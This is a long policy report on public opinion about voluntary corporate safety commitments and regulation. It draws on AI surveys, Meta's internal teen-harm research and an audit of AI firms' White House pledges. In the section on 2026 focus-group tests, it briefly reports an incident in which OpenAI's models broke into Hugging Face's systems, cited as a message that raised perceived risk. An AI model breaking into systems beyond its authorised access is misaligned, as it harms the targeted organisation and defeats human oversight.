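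Malhotra, Monin and Tomz told people to suppose that companies had agreed to act, so their experiment measures the effect of a voluntary commitment that people take at face value. But a company that says a risk is manageable has to persuade people first.

### When a company's example helps the law

*Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* (Dana and Nadler, 2019) tested whether corporate action satisfies the public, because people think the private sector is handling the problem, or draws attention to the problem and convinces people that it needs a law. Its two studies looked at contested practices that companies had begun to adopt, such as sustainable forestry and cage-free eggs, and measured support for laws that would require them.

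The results fit the second prediction better. Announcements of a change in corporate practice could raise support for legislation, although the effect varied with people's political orientation. Dana and Nadler suggest that legislators use corporate endorsements when they explain a bill to the public.

Dana and Nadler's finding is compatible with that of Malhotra, Monin and Tomz because the two teams asked about different kinds of law. The laws Dana and Nadler asked about would have required every company to do what some already did. When a restaurant chain switches to cage-free eggs, it gives people some evidence that the practice is affordable, so requiring other chains to switch seems a smaller step. The laws in the earlier experiment went far beyond anything the companies had offered, and a company's voluntary step gives people no reason to support a law that goes so much further.

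Voluntary action may therefore raise support for a law that requires the same thing and lower support for one that requires more. That would fit the case of DuPont, whose promise to stop making chlorofluorocarbons made a worldwide ban look affordable. This is a guess, since the two teams also studied different issues and different people. If it is right, an AI company that publishes its safety tests would raise support for a disclosure law and lower support for a halt to AI development, a trade many companies would accept.

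### Good news and bad news about AI

Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, tested messages about AI rather than promises by companies. They randomly assigned 2,142 Americans to five groups. Two groups read that AI could cut energy use in US buildings by about 8 per cent by 2050, and by 40 per cent if combined with efficiency policies and low-carbon power. Two others read that adding AI to every Google search would use as much electricity as Ireland. Within each pair, one text cited a scientist's work and the other a news article. The fifth group read nothing. Participants then rated, on scales from −100 to 100, AI's likely effect on the environment and their support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies.

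The texts changed beliefs about AI's environmental effect roughly five times as much as they changed support for regulation. The positive texts raised the rating of that effect by 20.5 points and lowered support for regulation by 4.2. The negative texts lowered the rating by 29.4 points and raised support by 5.4. Average support was about 42 among people who read nothing and about 37 among those who read the positive texts, so even the latter group still clearly favored regulation.

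The evidence that good news lowers support is also weak. The fall of 4.2 points is not statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level (p = 0.069). The version that cited a news article lowered support by 6.0 points, which is significant (p = 0.034). Both p-values come from one-sided tests, which look for a change only in the predicted direction. Brodeur and colleagues were justified in using these tests because they had registered their predictions in advance, but the more common two-sided test would double both p-values, and neither result would be significant. The paper's abstract reports the fall without these qualifications.

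The positive texts raised support for government subsidies for AI-controlled heating and cooling by 15.4 points, more than three times the change in support for regulation. They made people little more hopeful about AI in general, while the negative texts lowered expectations of its effect on humanity by 10.5 points. These results aren't fully comparable, because the positive texts described one use of AI in buildings and the negative texts described AI as a whole.

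The positive texts also differ from the claim that AI risk is manageable. They described a benefit but didn't address whether anyone could control AI's own electricity use, and they came from a scientist or a journalist. A company speaking about its own product might persuade fewer people.

Bad news about AI can raise support for very strict measures. In experiments with Americans, *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024) found that reading about deceptive uses of AI in elections increased support for stricter oversight, for putting safety ahead of innovation, and for stopping AI development and use completely. Even among people who had not read about the deception, 39 per cent of Republicans and 28 per cent of Democrats supported such a ban.

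A real incident may also persuade people more than a company's warning. In July and August 2026 the research firm Engagious played scripts about AI risk to focus groups of conservative and liberal men and women, who recorded their reactions on dials. The first script cited warnings by Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not. For the second round, the firm replaced the executives' warnings with an account of how OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face's systems. Catastrophic risk then seemed much more plausible to both sides, and many participants, most of whom had not heard of the incident, were horrified.

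Engagious also changed other parts of the script between the rounds, and focus groups cannot measure the size of an effect. Still, participants in the first round supported all six proposed rules whether or not they worried about catastrophe. The incident changed what participants feared more than which policies they would accept. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) also favour concrete examples in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. After testing messages on 1,063 people, they argue that talking about jobs, relationships and mental health engages the public better than talking about extinction.

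No published experiment appears to have tested an AI company's safety reassurance directly. Engagious came closest with an optimistic script about AI's benefits. Participants did not believe many of its promises about health, food and the economy, but those promises differ from a claim that a product is safe. A good experiment would give everyone the same account of an incident, such as a chatbot that encouraged a teenager to hurt himself, and vary only the company's reply. Participants would read either a denial, a claim that the risk is manageable, the same claim with an outside audit attached, or no reply. The experiment would then measure support for both mild and strict laws. Researchers could later tell half the participants that the safeguards had failed, to see whether the earlier reassurance made people angrier.

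### Who should write the rules

Companies that call a risk manageable often ask to design the rules themselves. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, tested how people feel about that in a December 2025 survey of 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each person chose one proposal from each of nine pairs of AI regulations, which covered the workplace, policing and warfare. The proposals varied at random in their purpose (people's safety or technological innovation), in who would develop them (government authorities or technology firms), and in whether they applied nationally or internationally. This method, called a conjoint experiment, lets researchers measure the influence of each feature separately.

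A proposal's purpose affected people's choices far more than who wrote it. People chose proposals aimed at safety 12 percentage points more often than those aimed at innovation, but government proposals only about 3 points more often than company ones. These gaps somewhat understate the preferences, because the two proposals had the same purpose in about 43 per cent of pairs, and the same author in a similar share. People chose the safety proposal about 60 per cent of the time when it was paired with an innovation one, and the government proposal about 53 per cent of the time when it was paired with a company one.

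The preference for government also varied by country. People in China, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States preferred government, Brazilians slightly preferred technology firms, and Indians and South Africans had no clear preference. Across all seven countries together, people had no clear preference on AI in the workplace. The preference for government was 3 to 4 points stronger on the second and third subjects people considered than on the first. It averaged only about 3 points, so people had almost no preference on the first subject.

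These results are encouraging for a company that wants to write its own rules. By the same figures, respondents would rate a safety proposal from technology firms above an innovation proposal from a government. On average, they rated even the less popular kinds of proposal above the midpoint of the scale. But the experiment stated each proposal's purpose as a fact, whereas a real company would have to convince people that its rules were meant to protect them.

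Trust in companies may affect how strict people want the rules to be more than whether they want any. Lundgren and Tallberg found no significant link between trust in technology firms and agreement that AI requires regulation. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) used a 2023 US survey that asked about tougher measures, including slowing AI development and banning advanced systems, and found that people who trusted AI companies more were less inclined to support them. Neither result shows that trust causes the difference, since people who like technology may both trust its makers and dislike limits on it.

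When surveys offer more choices than "government" or "companies", Americans often choose a mixture of public and private control. Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026), in *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, asked 2,000 US adults whom they would trust to manage the most powerful AI systems: the US government, another country's government, a single company, a partnership between government and business, a partnership of several countries, or no overseer. People favoured the two kinds of partnership, even though they had said that American dominance in AI was very important to them.

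### What Americans tell pollsters

Americans can approve of a company's promise without trusting the company. In 2023, Ipsos' *Are the latest AI safeguards enough?* found that most Americans supported the voluntary safeguards that AI companies had agreed on with the White House. But many doubted that technology companies would develop AI responsibly or that the federal government could regulate it.

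In June 2026 the survey firm Verasight asked 1,690 adults about the regulations that AI companies had proposed for their own industry. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports that 43.3 per cent thought the proposals mainly served the companies, 9.1 per cent thought they mainly protected the public, 14.8 per cent saw both motives equally, and 32.8 per cent were unsure. Nearly two-thirds of those with an opinion therefore thought the proposals mainly served the companies, which puts a company at a disadvantage when it offers its own rules as proof of good faith.

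People can support a rule while suspecting the motives of whoever proposed it. In the same survey, 89 per cent supported compulsory disclosure of safety tests, and the same share supported independent review before release. Eighty per cent would let the federal government block a risky system. If companies and the government disagreed about safety, 49 per cent wanted the government to have the final say and 16 per cent wanted the companies to have it.

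The AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation but describes its research as independent, asked more directly about voluntary action in a survey of 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June 2026. Its report, *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), found that 65 per cent preferred required government review of the most capable models and 22 per cent preferred voluntary review. Similarly, 62 per cent preferred government-led safety standards and 24 per cent company-led ones. Support for required review was lower among voters under 35, at 50 per cent.

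The gap between government and companies is much wider here than in Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment. One reason is that the institute asked people to choose on that point alone, whereas Lundgren and Tallberg's respondents had to weigh it against two others. Another is that a voluntary review may never happen, while Lundgren and Tallberg described company proposals as regulation that would take effect.

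The University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center, which does not campaign on AI, also found a majority for more regulation when it surveyed 1,330 adult citizens in February and March 2026. *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* reports that 65 per cent thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, and 8 per cent thought it had done too much. Seventy-seven per cent of Democrats and 53 per cent of Republicans said "too little".

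People who are optimistic about AI are less likely to want more regulation, but many still do. Among Americans who expected AI's effect on the country to be very negative, 83 per cent said the government had done too little. So did 43 per cent of those who expected it to be very positive, a group that made up only 7 per cent of Americans. Even if optimism caused the whole difference, turning every pessimist into an enthusiast would still leave more than two in five of them wanting more regulation.

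People can also find the industry's argument convincing and reject its conclusion. In the summer of 2025, researchers at the University of Maryland gave 1,202 adults a briefing and the strongest arguments for and against regulation, which experts from each side had reviewed. One argument against regulation was that private companies can deal with risks faster than the government can, which comes close to the manageable-risk claim. According to the Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), between 59 and 69 per cent found the arguments against regulation convincing, and between 77 and 84 per cent found the arguments for it convincing. In the end, 79 per cent wanted AI programs that make important decisions about people's lives to pass a government test before use, compared with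 81 per cent in 2024.

This is the best survey evidence that the argument fails to win majority support once people have heard a reply to it. Everyone surveyed heard both sides, so the results can't show how many people the argument persuaded. In ordinary politics, people may hear only the company's side.

### What the wording of a question can do

Survey answers depend heavily on the alternative offered. The AI Policy Institute asked two questions about a ban on local data centres, the buildings that house AI computers, and worded the ban identically in both. When the alternative was data centres with no AI-specific rules, 57 per cent chose the ban. Only 38 per cent did when the alternative included compulsory safety, security and transparency rules. Likewise, 63 per cent preferred a temporary ban on more powerful AI to no regulation, but only 21 per cent preferred it to mandatory standards.

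Voluntary programmes could reduce support for strict laws in a similar way, by giving people an acceptable alternative. But the rules in these questions were compulsory, and the institute's result on required and voluntary review suggests that most voters notice the difference when a pollster points it out.

Wording affects support even when the subject stays the same. The institute asked eight questions about federal oversight, and support ranged from 59 per cent for national-security testing to 78 per cent for mandatory standards over no regulation. It also found 86 per cent in favour of a guaranteed "off switch" for the most powerful systems, but did not say what the switch would be. It might mean cutting the power to a data centre or withdrawing customers' access to a model, and companies could support a law requiring one but oppose a law requiring the other.

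The answer options in Verasight's question on company proposals may also have affected the result. The self-serving option explained how companies could shape regulations in their own favour, which may have suggested the idea to people who had never considered it. The protective option required respondents to believe that the companies were "genuinely trying to prevent harm". Plainer options might have narrowed the gap, though probably not from 43 to 9.

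Naming a politician can also change people's answers. Verasight asked its sample about a plan to make AI companies transfer 50 per cent of their stock to a publicly owned fund. It told a random half that the plan came from Senator Bernie Sanders, a left-wing independent. Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026) reports that naming him lowered support from 69 to 64 per cent overall, and from 59 to 48 per cent among Republicans. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta found almost no difference between a scientist and a journalist as messengers. The messenger may matter mainly when people know the messenger's politics.

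Companies' defenders can weaken support for regulation by attacking the critic instead of defending the product. Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, told Congress in 2021 that the company knew its products harmed children. Grow Progress' *Regulating Facebook* (2021) reports that messages portraying her as a Democratic operative lowered Republican support for regulating Facebook. Messages that appealed to conservative values or came from a Republican senator reversed the drop. These results call for some caution because Grow Progress sells message testing and is describing its own product.

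Support for regulation also depends on what the government would regulate. The Reuters Institute's *Most people want platforms (not governments) to be responsible for moderating content* reports that in eight countries, most people wanted online platforms, not governments, to be responsible for deciding what content to allow, and wanted the platforms to do more against false information. Someone with this view can still want the government to test AI models, because safety tests mostly don't carry the risk of censorship that rules about speech do. A company facing regulation therefore has reason to describe a safety rule as a rule about speech.

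### Why majority support does not produce a law

Supporting a rule in a poll is easier than passing one, because legislators have to agree on a text, find time for it and accept that somebody will lose by it. In early 2013, after the shooting at Sandy Hook Elementary School, about nine in ten Americans told pollsters they supported background checks for all gun buyers. That April, a proposal to extend the checks won 54 votes in the US Senate, six short of the 60 it needed. Public support for compulsory disclosure of AI safety tests is about as high as it was for those checks.

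How strongly people feel often matters more than how many agree. Gun owners who opposed the checks were more likely to vote on that issue alone than the much larger number of people who mildly favoured them. Few people have followed AI policy closely enough to punish a politician over it. When Verasight asked whether people trusted the government or Anthropic more to judge the safety of a model at the centre of a public dispute, 56 per cent said they did not know enough about the situation to have an opinion. Only 16 per cent of voters in the AI Policy Institute's survey wanted to bar states from regulating AI, but federal preemption is still on the agenda in Congress.

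A company can block a law without winning over the public if it keeps the law from reaching a vote. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz's results for activists and officials may therefore matter more than those for voters, because activists have to organise a campaign and officials have to write the rules. Even committed people often don't act. When the researchers emailed 10,710 people who had signed the climate petition seven months earlier and asked them to choose between petitions for and against a ban on fracking, only 16 per cent clicked through. When so few people act, a voluntary programme that satisfies a small number of them can weaken a campaign while the polls hardly change.

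## Internal documents and outside tests of whether the risks were under control

A voluntary programme can satisfy activists and officials only while they believe it works, and the company running it usually knows more than they do about whether it does. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, is the best-documented case. Leaks and lawsuits have revealed much of what its researchers learned about teenagers, so anyone can now compare those findings with what its executives said at the time.

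### What Meta's researchers found

The fullest account is Lieff Cabraser's *Plaintiffs’ Corrected Omnibus Opposition to Defendants’ Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025), a brief that lawyers filed for school districts suing Meta, TikTok, Snap and Google. It describes these studies, among others:

| Year | Design | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Survey of 5,793 randomly chosen users | A third had felt worse about themselves on Instagram for "several months to a year" |
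| 2019 | Survey of 30,000 Instagram users in May, repeated in October | Teenagers had significantly more bad experiences than adults in 11 of 18 problem areas |
| 2019 | Survey of 2,503 users aged 13 to 17 | One in five said Instagram made them feel worse about themselves |
| 2020 | Pilot for Project Mercury, in which people stopped using Facebook for a week | They reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and comparison with others |
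| 2022 | Survey and interviews with over 1,000 mental health clinicians | 85% of those in the US thought social media could be addictive |
| 2023 | Study following 4,000 US teenagers through a school year | In early results, 37% had little awareness of their own Instagram use and 28% had trouble controlling it |
| 2023 | Survey of 30,000 adults and 30,000 teenagers in 12 countries | Nearly 40% of young people had little awareness of their Instagram use and 20% had little control over it |

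In the 2019 survey of teenagers, 6 per cent of those who had wanted to kill themselves, not of all teenagers, said that the wish had started on Instagram. Surveys like this also record what teenagers believe caused their feelings, and teenagers may overestimate or underestimate Instagram's effect.

### What executives told Congress

At a U.S. House committee hearing on 25 March 2021, Representative Cathy McMorris Rodgers asked Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, whether too much passive screen time harms children's mental health. He answered, "I don't think that the research is conclusive on that", and added that using social apps to connect with other people can be good for mental health. When she asked whether the company had studied its products' effects on children, he said he believed it had. Her time ran out before anyone asked what the studies had found.

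Zuckerberg's answer about the research was defensible, since scientists did disagree. But when he told Rodgers in 2021 that passive use "isn't necessarily negative", he was less forthcoming than his company had been in a December 2017 post. There the company acknowledged that people who mostly scroll without interacting report feeling worse afterwards.

The company's written answers to the Senate in December 2020 are harder to defend. Senators had asked whether it could determine if heavier use by teenage girls correlated with signs of depression or anxiety, and it answered "No" to both. Lieff Cabraser calls this a lie and cites a 2017 list of known negative effects on teenagers, the 2019 teen survey and the Mercury pilot. None of these measured whether girls who used the apps more were more depressed, so the company may not have had that result. But the senators had asked whether it could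 find out. Mercury's design combined surveys with logs of how much people used Facebook and Instagram, which is the kind of data needed to answer that question.

### Project Mercury

Meta could have learned more from Mercury than from its surveys because Mercury was an experiment. If a survey finds that teenagers on Instagram are unhappy, the app may have made them unhappy, or unhappy teenagers may use it more. Late in 2019, Meta's researchers, working with the survey firm Nielsen, planned to ask a randomly chosen group to leave Facebook and Instagram for a month while another group kept using them as usual. Random selection makes the two groups similar at the start, so a later difference in mood probably comes from the break.

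After the week-long pilot, Meta cancelled the project, saying that bad press about the company had influenced people's answers. This objection has some merit, because people know when they have left Facebook, and those who have read that it is harmful may expect to feel better and then say that they do. Nick Clegg, who ran the company's public affairs, doubted that this could explain the whole effect. Another employee asked whether a leak of unpublished bad results would make Meta look like the tobacco companies.

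Meta's spokesman Andy Stone said the company had stopped the study because its method was flawed, and that the plaintiffs relied on "cherry-picked quotes and misinformed opinions", according to Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025). A flawed pilot is a better reason to run an improved study than to abandon the question, particularly for a company whose researchers had described their design as "of much higher quality" than the existing literature.

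The brief does not say how many people took part in the pilot or how much they improved. A later experiment suggests that the effect may have been small. Before the 2020 US election, academics and Meta researchers paid people to deactivate their accounts, some for six weeks and others for one. The experiment included 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users, according to Nieman Lab. In results released in 2025, the longer break from Facebook improved a combined measure of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.06 standard deviations, enough to move an average person from the 50th to about the 52nd percentile. For Instagram, the improvement was 0.04. All the participants were adults, but the Instagram effect appeared mainly among women under 25, the group closest to teenage girls.

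Meta took part in two experiments of the same kind, and both produced unwelcome results. Academics had the final say over publishing the election study, and they published it. Meta controlled the other, Mercury, which the public learned about from a lawsuit five years later.

### The 2021 leak and Meta's reply

In September 2021 The Wall Street Journal began publishing stories based on documents Frances Haugen had copied. The most damaging line, from an internal slide, was that Instagram made body image issues worse for one in three teenage girls. Meta replied that the figure covered only girls who already had such issues, and that on 11 of the 12 problems in the research, including loneliness and anxiety, more of the affected girls thought Instagram helped than hurt. Antigone Davis, the company's head of safety, defended the research along similar lines at a Senate hearing, transcribed in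 Rev's *Facebook Head of Safety Testimony on Mental Health Effects* (2021).

Meta was right that the slide's one-in-three figure applied only to girls with body image issues. If half of all girls had such issues, for example, the figure would be one in six girls overall. Meta's other point, that more girls felt better than felt worse, supports its case less. If an app makes 30 girls feel better and 20 feel worse, the 20 still need protection, and a company that says it has the risk under control has to say what it is doing for them.

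Meta also released annotated versions of the leaked slides that played down their conclusions. Some of the researchers were furious, and one complained that managers were "throwing us under the bus". Another accepted that the company had to publicly dispute that Instagram caused the harm, but asked why it was so hard to take responsibility internally for bad experiences that the company could do more to limit.

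Clegg, Meta's head of public affairs, thought the company was doing too little and had been asking for more resources for the same problem. In August 2021, weeks before the leak, he warned Zuckerberg by email that politicians in several countries were worried about young people's mental health. Fortune (2024) reports that he followed up in November with a scaled-down proposal, and that Meta does not appear to have approved anything.

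### Does social media harm teenagers?

In January 2024, Zuckerberg (2024) told the Senate that existing scientific work had not shown a causal link between social media and worse mental health in young people. He cited a report published the month before by the National Academies of Sciences, which advise the US government. The committee that wrote the report reviewed more than 300 studies and found that the research "did not support the conclusion" that social media changes adolescent mental health at the population level.

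That conclusion concerns teenagers as a whole. If an app makes 5 per cent of teenagers feel worse and another 5 per cent feel better by the same amount, a study of averages will find no effect. The committee described several ways in which platforms can hurt young people, and it did not declare social media safe. It also asked for design standards and complained that researchers could not get the companies' data.

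Jonathan Haidt, a social psychologist at New York University, is the best-known advocate of the opposite view. In *Social media is harming adolescents*, published in the *World Happiness Report*, Haidt and Rausch (2026) separate the question of whether ordinary use is reasonably safe for an individual child from the question of whether social media caused the rise in teenage mental illness after 2010. They set out seven lines of evidence on the first question and treat it as a mock civil case, according to After Babel's *Mountains of Evidence*. A civil claim only has to be more likely true than not, which is a lower standard than scientists usually apply before they call something a cause. Haidt and Rausch and the National Academies could therefore both be right by their own standards. But Haidt and Rausch also argue that the harm is large enough to show up across the population, which the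 committee's review did not support.

Candice Odgers, a psychologist at the University of California, Irvine, argued in *Nature* in 2024 that the research does not support Haidt's account of an epidemic of mental illness caused by phones and social media. Large studies mostly find small or mixed associations, and she thinks these may arise because teenagers who are already struggling spend more time online or use social media differently. She worries that blaming social media will distract from other causes and from treatment.

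Two large studies that followed children over time had different results. In 2025 Jason Nagata and colleagues reported on nearly 12,000 American children who were 9 or 10 when the study began. When a child's social media use rose, depressive symptoms tended to be higher a year later, but a rise in symptoms did not predict more use. This is evidence against Odgers's explanation, though the effects were small. University of Manchester researchers tracked 25,000 pupils aged 11 to 14 over three school years and found no sign that heavier use led to more anxiety or depression the following year.

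The experiments are disputed too. Christopher Ferguson, a psychologist, pooled 27 of them in 2024 and found an average effect that he could not distinguish from zero. In a commentary, Haidt and Zachary Rausch object that he combined breaks from social media of a day or so, when regular users may miss the app, with breaks of several weeks, which tend to improve mood.

Heavy use of social media may well make some teenagers more depressed, but the average effect looks small and nobody has shown that it explains the rise in mental illness. Other harms can be traced to a platform without a statistical model, as when a stranger sends a 14-year-old a sexual message on Instagram. In 2021 Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineering director who had returned as a consultant, worked on a survey in which about one in eight users aged 13 to 15 reported an unwanted sexual advance on Instagram in the previous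 week.

The scientific dispute also does not settle whether Meta was candid. The company could have found signs that its product might cause depression and not disclosed them, even if nobody has proved that it does. In 2024, Zuckerberg referred to the "existing body of scientific work", which did not include the studies his company had kept to itself. One week-long pilot would not have proved harm, but it would have given the senators a reason to ask for the full experiment.

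### Safeguards that few teenagers used

Meta pointed to its safety tools to show that it had the risk under control. Instagram launched "Take a Break" in December 2021, the day before its head, Adam Mosseri, testified to the Senate. The tool reminds users to stop after they have been scrolling for a while, but they had to switch it on themselves. Instagram said in its announcement that more than 90 per cent of teenagers who set the reminders in early tests kept them on.

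It left out how many teenagers had set reminders. If 2 in every 100 teenagers turn a reminder on and 90 per cent of those keep it, fewer than 2 in 100 use it. In the states' trial against Meta in Oakland, California, in August 2026, Mosseri admitted that he had promoted new teen safety tools without disclosing that few teenagers had used them in early testing, SBS reports. He said that fewer teenagers had used "Take a Break" than he had hoped and that he wished Instagram had fixed it sooner, according to Michigan Public (2026).

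Instagram fixed this simply by making the reminder the default for teenagers when it introduced separate teen accounts in 2024. The Next Web's *Adam Mosseri testified that Instagram’s Take a Break feature helped less* reports the states' argument that Meta knew the tool was failing, withheld the data even after the states sued in 2023, and released the effective version only under legal pressure. BNN Bloomberg's *Instagram chief takes the stand in a trial pitting Meta against states* (2026) reports that Mosseri objected to the focus on a single feature and said that Instagram launches many and improves them over time. He also denied hiding safety information from the public, according to *Meta settles with states in landmark social media addiction case* (Zahn, Katersky and colleagues, 2026).

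Products are often weak at launch and improve later, so the slow start does not show bad faith. Withholding the adoption figures is more serious, because parents and senators were deciding whether they still needed to act.

Many of Meta's other tools rely on parents. The 2023 study of 4,000 teenagers found no association between parental supervision and how well teenagers said they could control their use. Supervision may still help, because parents may keep a closer watch on teenagers who are already struggling, which would hide the benefit. But the result gave Meta little reason to be confident that parental controls would solve the problem.

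Mosseri may not have seen all of this. In July 2023 employees were preparing a presentation on young people's well-being for him and other Instagram leaders, and changed it after a company lawyer reviewed the slides. Their messages mentioned "litigation risk" and a wish to avoid "more facebook files", according to Daily Journal's *Instagram chief pressed on efforts to limit 'exposure' to teen safety concerns* (2026). Mosseri learned in court that a lawyer had told staff to limit certain data they showed him, according to Engadget's *Adam Mosseri says it's 'news to me'*. Any company facing lawsuits has lawyers check what employees write down. If the lawyers also keep bad results from executives, those executives can sincerely tell Congress that things are going well.

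The choice of measure can also make a risk look smaller. In his 2021 testimony, Zuckerberg proposed that large platforms regularly report how much harmful content they find. Meta's own reports give the share of views that go to content that breaks its rules, which is usually a small fraction of 1 per cent. If 5 in every 10,000 views are of bullying, and bullying reaches everyone equally, a teenager who sees 1,000 posts a week has about a 39 per cent chance of seeing some that week. Béjar's survey asked users what had happened to them, which is closer to what parents want to know.

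### What the lawyers' documents can prove

The plaintiffs chose their quotations from a very large collection of internal documents. Bloomberg Law's *‘Massive Legal Siege’ Against Social Media Companies Looms* (2025) reports that the documents in the two main groups of lawsuits run to millions of pages. The brief does not show how many studies found that Instagram benefited teenagers, or how often managers accepted a researcher's advice. RNZ (2025) reports that Meta, TikTok and Snap all said the filing gave a misleading picture.

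How the documents were selected matters less for showing what someone knew. A single dated slide is enough to prove that employees had a result before an executive spoke, however many other slides there were. It does not prove that the executive had read it, or that the result was right or typical. Mercury is strong evidence that Meta had found signs of harm and kept quiet about them, but much weaker evidence of how much harm Facebook does.

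The courts did not settle the matter either. The brief was meant to show that the facts were disputed enough to need a trial. In February 2026 a federal judge let a Kentucky school district's claims go ahead, according to Bloomberg Law's *Social Media Giants Lose Last Bid to Avoid Trials With Schools* (2026), but the ruling did not decide whether they were true. Meta settled with the states the day after Mosseri began testifying. Zuckerberg never testified in Oakland, the jury gave no verdict, and Meta denied the allegations, according to Insurance Journal's *Meta Agrees to Pay Up to $18 Billion Over Social Media Claims* (2026). Juries and judges elsewhere have found against the company, but on different claims and evidence.

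### Testing Instagram's tools from outside

Outsiders can check whether a safety tool works without internal documents, by opening an account and trying it. Béjar did this in 2025 with Cybersecurity for Democracy, a research group at New York University and Northeastern University, and several child-safety organisations. Their report, *Teen Accounts, Broken Promises*, covered 47 of the safety tools that Instagram had announced for teenagers. The testers set up teen and adult accounts and acted out realistic situations, including attempts to get round the protections.

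They judged that 8 of the 47 tools (17 per cent) worked as advertised, 9 (19 per cent) reduced harm but had limitations, and 30 (64 per cent) were ineffective or no longer existed. Some failures were basic. For example, Instagram blocked a teen account from searching for "skinny thighs", a phrase linked to eating disorders, but Reuters found that the search worked if the user left out the space.

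Meta said the report misrepresented its tools and how families use them. It also said that teenagers in its protected accounts saw less sensitive content, received less unwanted contact and spent less time on Instagram at night. Those claims are about outcomes, while Béjar's team tested whether each tool worked, so both sides could be partly right. One good default, such as making every teenager's account private, may matter more to children's safety than the failure of twenty minor tools, but a count of tools gives them all the same weight. The count also combines abandoned tools with broken ones, which makes the total look worse than it should if Meta replaced some of the abandoned tools with better ones.

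Béjar is also a committed critic of Meta. In August 2026 he testified against the company and told jurors that Instagram took a "don't ask, don't tell" approach to children (Ortutay, 2026, *Instagram took ‘don’t ask, don’t tell’ approach to kids, former engineer testifies*). But anyone with a spare phone can repeat most of the tests to check his results.

According to Newsday, a 2025 report found that Instagram recommended sexual content and material about self-harm to researchers' teen test accounts. Meta called the report "misleading, dangerously speculative". Test accounts can prove that such recommendations happen, but measuring how many real teenagers get them requires Meta's own data. According to *An Update on the Harms of Social Media on Teen Mental Health* (Kuntz, 2026), the August 2026 settlement requires Meta to hire an independent auditor, who will report to the states for five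 years. The settlement also bars Meta from making misleading statements about its safety features.

### Scoring AI companies on their promises

Nobody has comparable internal records from AI companies, so the best check on their early promises uses what they have published. In July 2023 seven companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, which most Americans supported in the Ipsos poll. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, worded as in the original text, and looked for evidence that each of the 16 companies had met each one by the end of 2024.

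The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI came first with 83, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77, Microsoft with 73, and Amazon and Meta with 67 each. Nine others scored between 37 and 53, and Apple, which had signed less than six months before the cut-off, scored 13. The results varied even more by topic:

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated audio and images | 92% |
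| Publishing models' abilities, limits and test results | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 55% |
| Sharing safety information with companies and governments | 53% |
| Attacking their own models to find dangers ("red-teaming") | 35% |
| Using AI on major social problems | 35% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Protecting model weights | 17% or 23% |

Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and a thief who copies them can run the model without the company's safeguards. The paper scores the signatories' security for model weights at 17 per cent in its abstract and 23 per cent in its results. The whole difference comes from Palantir, which scores zero in the introduction but meets all three indicators in the detailed table. Either way, most of the signatories had published nothing that met any part of this commitment.

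The highest average is inflated because companies that make no audio or image models received full scores for marking AI-generated audio and images. The eight companies that do make such models averaged 84 per cent, still higher than the average for any other commitment.

A score of zero means Wang and colleagues found no adequate public evidence, not that the company did nothing. Only one of the eight commitments required public reporting, and a company may have good reason not to disclose how it protects its model weights. The six top scorers all belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that helps its members document their safety work. Those companies may be safer than the others, or they may only publish more of what they do.

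The scores can also be too generous. Meta received the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, although Wang and colleagues note that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. They gave credit for a helpful step even when a company was also doing the opposite, partly because the White House text was so vague. This vagueness also made scoring difficult. Two people independently scored every company and agreed on 76 per cent of the 480 decisions, compared with about half if they had guessed.

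Even a perfect score would not show that a company had its risks under control. An indicator can show that a company tested a model for dangerous abilities, but not whether it tested well or how it responded to a bad result. The audit also does not show whether the promise made any difference, since a company might have published the same material anyway.

Later audits measured different things. In December 2025 the *Foundation Model Transparency Index*, a Stanford-led project that some of the same researchers work on, gave AI developers an average of 40 points out of 100 for openness, down from 58 the year before. The index had changed its questions and added several secretive companies, so the drop does not mean every company had become less open. That month the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, graded eight companies on their safety practices more broadly, and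 none scored above a C+.

These audits still rely largely on what companies choose to disclose, as Meta's critics had to before 2021. Outsiders can test a chatbot by talking to it, much as Béjar's team tested Instagram, but they can't learn this way who inside the company has access to the model's weights or what an unpublished safety study found.

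## Social media and teenagers: which rules were delayed and which came

Meta offered legislatures in several countries much the same reassurance about teenagers, but the results differed widely. Australia passed a minimum-age law for social media less than three months after announcing it. The US Congress passed its main statute on children online in 1998 and has not replaced it.

### What Meta offered

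Facebook, which renamed itself Meta in 2021, began asking for regulation before harm to teenagers became the main complaint against it. In March 2019 Zuckerberg wrote in The Washington Post that the internet needed new rules on harmful content, elections, privacy and moving personal data between services. The FTC was then investigating Facebook's handling of personal data, and in July the company agreed to pay a $5bn penalty.

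Facebook then advertised heavily for "updated" internet regulation, arguing that Congress had last passed comprehensive rules in 1996. In March 2021 Zuckerberg proposed that platforms keep their Section 230 protection only if they had adequate systems for finding and removing unlawful content. Facebook already had such systems, while smaller rivals might have had to build them. The proposal would not have required any changes to Instagram's feed, notifications or like counts.

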